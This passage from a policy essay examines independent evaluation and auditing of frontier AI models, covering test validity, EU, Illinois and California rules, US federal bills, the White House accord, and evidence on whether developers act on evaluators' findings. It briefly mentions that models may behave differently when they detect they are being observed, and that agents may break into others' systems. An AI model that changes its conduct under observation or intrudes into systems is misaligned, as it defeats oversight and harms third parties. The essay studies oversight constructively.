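The expert standards clearly helped, but a correlation of 0.37 is weak. It accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how the experts ranked whole answers, which are what readers see. The comparison also favoured Forum AI's judge, because its engineers had tuned it on examples labelled by experts, whereas the two agents saw no labels and got one round of revision. So the results don't justify the paper's stronger conclusion that prompt engineering alone can't close the gap.

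A different panel of experts might also set different standards, as the paper acknowledges, and Forum AI would have to find new experts for medicine or defence. The judge in this comparison used Anthropic's Claude Code. An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still rely on the developer's model to mark the answers, so the marking may overlook any errors that model tends to miss.

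### Plans, repeats and tests after release

Evaluators could answer Batalis's two questions by registering a plan before testing that states what the test measures and which result would count against the claim. In the rice exercise, for example, the testers could have said beforehand how well the generalists would have to do for Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed. Registering a plan does not guarantee that the test is a good one, however.

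A second evaluator can check whether the first made a mistake. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's law on frontier AI, separates assessment into four categories: replicating a developer's capability tests, checking that the company follows its own safety policy, attacking its safeguards, and judging whether the policy is adequate. A company could pass the check on following its policy even if that policy ignores the main danger.

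Replication is most informative when the evaluators vary something. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that an outside auditor could run each model with both the company's preferred software and a standard set-up, and report both scores so that readers could see how much of a high score came from the set-up. The auditor would get the model at least a week before release, though according to the post it is hard to verify that the public later gets the same version. Governments have also begun to work together. Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

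Testing after release helps when earlier results are out of date, but it takes more work than it seems. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, an evaluator would need about 1,100 questions before the update and another 1,100 after it. It would need to repeat this for every subject it cared about.

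Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real conversations don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Sampling can measure how often a known fault occurs in real use, but evaluators should test directly whether a model helps people make weapons, rather than wait for it to appear in a sample.

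### Can evaluators keep up?

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that built the model. That is probably stricter than necessary, since a financial auditor can examine a bank without employing a trader for every trading desk. But METR's team at Anthropic has six people, who can't have expertise in everything a frontier developer does.

Computing power is expensive, but more funding can solve that problem. Testing 20 models ten times each on Artificial Analysis's index would cost about $1.7 million, at $8,700 a run. Money helps less with a shortage of hard tasks, because good new ones are slow as well as costly to write. METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks when it tested Mythos 5. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe a similar dilemma in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*: standard benchmarks have validity problems,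 while tests made for a particular case rarely work on a large scale.

Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Taylor set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. He wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal checks of a system's reasoning, and cites AI-written mathematics as a success. When a model supplies a proof that a computer can verify, the reader doesn't need to trust the model or its developer. Nobody knows how to write a proof that a chatbot won't harm a lonely teenager, but evaluators should use formal checks wherever they can.

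### When a weak test carries an independent name

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. The distinction between access and evidence is important because an evaluator may have a desk, a laptop and a pile of records and still have no test that could settle the question. Chiodo says giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done.

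The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. This last danger is greatest when readers trust an evaluator's name but know little about its test.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and the test catches only 40% of dangerous ones. A pass should then lower a reader's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 6%. A hospital that assumes the test catches 95% because it is independent would lower its estimate to about 0.6%, and might skip checks it would have made if the developer had reported the same result. Evaluators could reduce this risk by publishing, with every pass, how often the test catches deliberately planted flaws.

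## What makes developers accept outside evaluation and act on it?

Most outside evaluation of frontier models still happens only if the developer agrees to it. Charnock and colleagues collected the promises in companies' safety policies, where Anthropic provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, also describes outside assessment as something firms use "where appropriate". A developer can hardly break such a promise, because it decides for itself when outside evaluation is appropriate.

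Developers have their own reasons to invite evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that outside evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. A company with a good product gains if customers believe its claims. This incentive is weakest for a company that expects bad results.

### What the rules require

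Governments have begun to take some of the choice away from developers. The table lists the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it requires | When | Penalty for a developer that avoids outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, linked to the AI Act) | Signatories have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with two exceptions | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | None under the Code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
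| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |
| California SB 813 (law) | The state designates IVOs that show expertise and independence | By 2028 | None, because developers needn't use them |
| California AB 1405 (law) | AI auditors register with the state | By 2029 | None, because developers needn't hire one |
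| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | The state may choose up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot | Passed in May 2026 | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies hire an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Licensed IVOs assess large frontier developers | Not law | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing by IVOs | Not law | No release without approval |
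| SAFE AI Act (draft proposal) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before use | Not law, and mostly delayed by 18 months if passed | The government could block release |

### Europe's rule and its two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by red teaming, but lets developers do this themselves. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and the Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

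A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating every test on a slightly smaller version of an old model would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a company can't hire experts if there are none. But the developer makes the safety comparison itself, so if it underestimates the new model's risks, it may also exclude the outsiders who could have corrected it. The exception for failed searches could cover many models while so few organisations can do the work. A developer could also make a search fail by offering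 too little time or money, unless European officials examine the terms.

The Code doesn't bind companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025. They still have to comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't. But a developer that skipped outside evaluation could argue that its own tests were enough to comply.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois passed the first American state law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. The senate approved it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) calls the audits a significant change from self-reported compliance.

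The audit duty in Illinois's AI safety law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause, in one incident, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. An auditor working under it would therefore have no reason to examine whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier.

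Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls, and explains any departures. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, to protect the auditor's independence, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must supply everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material.

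These rules are stronger than anything developers have promised in their safety policies, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as in Gujarat. The developer also writes the framework and has a reason to keep it weak, because the state can fine the developer for breaking it. The auditor must recommend improvements, but McDermott's list of penalties doesn't include one for ignoring them.

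The fines are also small. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, whereas a 3% fine under the European law would be $1.5 billion. A thorough audit could easily cost more than the fine for skipping it. Most large companies would still rather not break a law publicly, and the state attorney general can sue again each time they do.

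Legislators moved the audits from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications after hearing concerns from Anthropic, a state agency and others, The X Radio reports. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the house, said that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work. They may be able to check paperwork and internal controls, but it is doubtful that they can already judge whether a model could help design a weapon. The extra year may therefore improve the audits if new evaluators use it to train.

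President Trump's administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may leave Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York. The Illinois law lets developers avoid duplicate rules by following a federal standard instead, but only if the state recognises that standard and it also requires independent audits. A federal rule without audits wouldn't excuse them unless Congress overrode the state law.

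### Licensed evaluators that nobody has to use

Kalkar and colleagues explain that under SB 813, passed in September 2026, California will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to submit their models to an IVO or an auditor.

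Such a list could still help a hospital or school that wants an independent evaluation, because it could choose a designated organisation instead of judging evaluators itself. A later law could also require developers to use a designated organisation. For now, though, a developer that doesn't want to know how its model performs can ignore the system.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary too. The chosen IVOs will assess AI products against standards the state sets. Fathom, which campaigned for the program, and Kalkar and colleagues both identify the measure that passed as House Bill 5222. Some accounts confuse it with Senate Bill 5, the state's main AI law of 2026. An earlier version of that bill contained a pilot with up to five outside verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Virginia has only asked a commission to study whether IVOs would work, and an Ohio bill for a voluntary licence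 is still a proposal.

### What Congress might do

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committees in the House of Representatives, one of which would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

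Three more ambitious proposals were under consideration by December, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who would test models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses them.

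The original FRONTIER bill, from July, would have required an assessment every six months. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator might have less to check a company against. SAFE has the strictest rules and is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

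Developers are also trying to shape these laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim's article is an opinion piece, and a company may have honest doubts about a regulator's competence. But Anthropic had promised only weeks earlier to let evaluators work inside its offices, so a company can welcome evaluators it invites while resisting a law that would let someone else send them.

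### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which the White House lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and dangerous knowledge of biology. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are effective. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with any problems they identify.

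The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, citing Reuters, quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day.

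A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Awkwardly, companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. Each company can set itself an easy standard, as in Illinois. And since the reports go to the board, the public may learn little beyond the auditor's name.

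The accord creates no legal duties and no penalties for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely told customers it had complied could still be sued for deception, but one that openly missed a deadline would probably face only criticism.

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red teaming and security, with mixed results. Researchers later scored what was known of the companies' practices, and gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%. On six of the commitments, at least one company earned full marks, and on five, at least one scored zero. Voluntary commitments seem to work best with companies already inclined to keep them.

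The accord does have one large advantage over the laws, which is speed. Its auditors are due within three months of the signing, while Illinois's audit duty begins almost 18 months after the governor's signature. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and legislators would then have some experience to work from.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

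Access and audits achieve little if the company changes nothing in response. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, is the most thorough attempt to find out how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

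The researchers classified a minority of these findings, 211, as adverse, meaning they came from tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that developers' own safety policies would treat as a credible hazard. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found a specific and proportionate public response from the company for 25 of the 179 and none for the other 154 (86%).

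Governments did little more. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include warnings that developers acted on, so it isn't the share they ignored. A change counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a new safeguard, a restriction on access or an alteration to the model, and if the company described it in public and explicitly connected it to the evaluator's finding. If a company repaired a weakness within a day but published nothing about it, the repair wouldn't count, even if METR reported it.

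Companies have several reasons to fix problems without saying so. Attackers can learn where to look from a detailed announcement, and it may help someone sue. Engineers may already have known about the flaw, or have heard about it from three evaluators at once, and see no reason to credit one of them. Some problems disappear when a new model replaces the old one, and nobody can say which report prompted the improvement. The study also relied on published reports, so it may have missed flaws that evaluators reported in confidence and developers fixed before release.

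If developers had fixed 60% of the significant problems but publicly credited the evaluator for only a quarter of the fixes, the study would have found responses to 15%, close to the 14% it did find. It would also have found about 14% if developers had fixed only those 25 problems and announced every one. The data can't separate these two cases, and the researchers are suitably careful, concluding that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. Casper has also co-written proposals for more outside evaluation, so he isn't neutral, but the definitions are stated openly enough for a sceptic to dispute them.

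But unannounced fixes are themselves a problem. A hospital that reads about a dangerous flaw but doesn't know about the fix can't take it into account when deciding whether to keep using the model. Other developers lose the chance to check their models for the same fault.

An announced fix may not work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. It also said that outside red teamers it had brought in confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that version before launch. Under the Belfer definition, the test is whether a company documented a specific fix, which it can do before any independent evaluator has confirmed that the fix works.

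### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI has no formal arrangements for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up. Those industries use quite different methods to get companies to act on outside findings.

American car makers have the strictest duty. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must tell the government within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars for free. It must then report every few months on how many it has repaired. Aviation regulators can go further and make it illegal to fly a plane until its owner has repaired it.

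When FDA inspectors find problems in a drug factory, they give the company a written list. If the company replies within 15 working days, the agency considers the reply before deciding whether to issue a formal warning. The agency publishes these warnings, and it can also publish a closing letter once it has confirmed that the company corrected the violations. OpenAI and the British institute couldn't complete that confirmation step for GPT-5.5.

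An evaluator can have influence without the power to give orders. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can only make recommendations. But when it addresses one to the transport secretary, the secretary must answer within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board also publishes the status of its recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires large platforms to explain why they reject an auditor's recommendations.

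The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, uses publicity as a threat. When it criticises an accounting firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. This gives firms a strong reason to act. The same approach could suit flaws in AI models that are dangerous to describe publicly. A year would be much too long, because the developer may have replaced the model by then, but 30 or 60 days might work.

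Charnock and colleagues propose a system close to the transport board's. After an embedded assessment, the developer would publish the recommendations it intended to adopt and its plan for adopting them, then report its progress. Kalkar and colleagues also want companies to document their corrections and want evaluators to retest them.

The most likely objection is that developers receive huge numbers of complaints, many of them wrong, and a duty to answer each one could take safety staff away from more serious work. The Belfer figures suggest that a narrower duty would be manageable, since the 211 adverse findings appeared over 42 months, or about five a month for the whole industry. The number would grow if evaluators knew that companies had to reply, but even ten times as many would be a small job for companies of this size.

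Evaluators can be mistaken, and a developer shouldn't have to weaken a good model because of a faulty test. Developers could be required to respond to every finding without being required to act on it. A developer that rejects a finding could publish its reasons for other experts to judge. For the most serious dangers, someone needs the authority to settle the dispute, because a developer that wrongly dismisses a warning about biological weapons may do irreversible harm while the argument continues.

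These systems also depend on being able to repair a faulty product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone within hours. But it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so responding to evaluators after release may be useless. For models with downloadable weights, the duty to respond has to apply before release.

### Could customers, insurers and courts do the job instead?

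Large customers can insist on outside evaluation without waiting for a law. American agencies already generally require cloud computing companies to get a security assessment from a recognised outside assessor. A government buying AI could require an evaluation before it signs, a written answer to each serious finding, and the right to stop paying if the company doesn't fix a problem. It could add these terms to its next contract rather than wait until 2028.

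Buyers who require outside testing mostly do so to protect themselves, so a school district buying an AI tutor has little reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model helps terrorists. Small customers have no bargaining power, and a developer with the best model may be able to refuse even large ones. Purchasing requirements are therefore most promising for catching ordinary faults in particular products, which the frontier audit laws largely don't cover.

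Insurers, who fund the American crash-test ratings, have a more direct interest in accurate tests. Nuclear power is an even closer model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute whose teams inspect one another's plants. The plants' ratings affect what operators pay for insurance, so a poor rating costs an operator money long before anything goes wrong. The industry runs the institute and keeps its reports confidential, so the arrangement is a better example of how to get companies to act than of how to inform the public.

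Insurance works less well for AI because insurers have little experience of the losses, so some now exclude claims involving generative AI from ordinary business policies. The worst risks are also too large to insure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $100,000. The insurer would be unwise to spend $1 million on an evaluation that removed the danger, even though the evaluation would save society $10 million in a single year. A law could narrow this gap by requiring developers to carry much more cover, or to share the cost of one another's disasters, as American nuclear operators must.

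Liability could push developers to act on outside findings even without a regulator. If an evaluator warns a company that its agents break into other people's systems and the company does nothing, a business they later break into will have a much stronger case in court. The SAFE AI draft would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim might then not need to prove carelessness, which is hard without access to the developer's records. Illinois, by contrast, left enforcement of its own law entirely to the attorney general, so a victim can't sue a developer for breaking it.

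Unless evaluation is mandatory, though, the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid evaluators. Legislators could also reward companies that cooperate. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. Legislators could instead limit the defence to developers that had publicly answered every serious finding and let an independent evaluator retest the fix.
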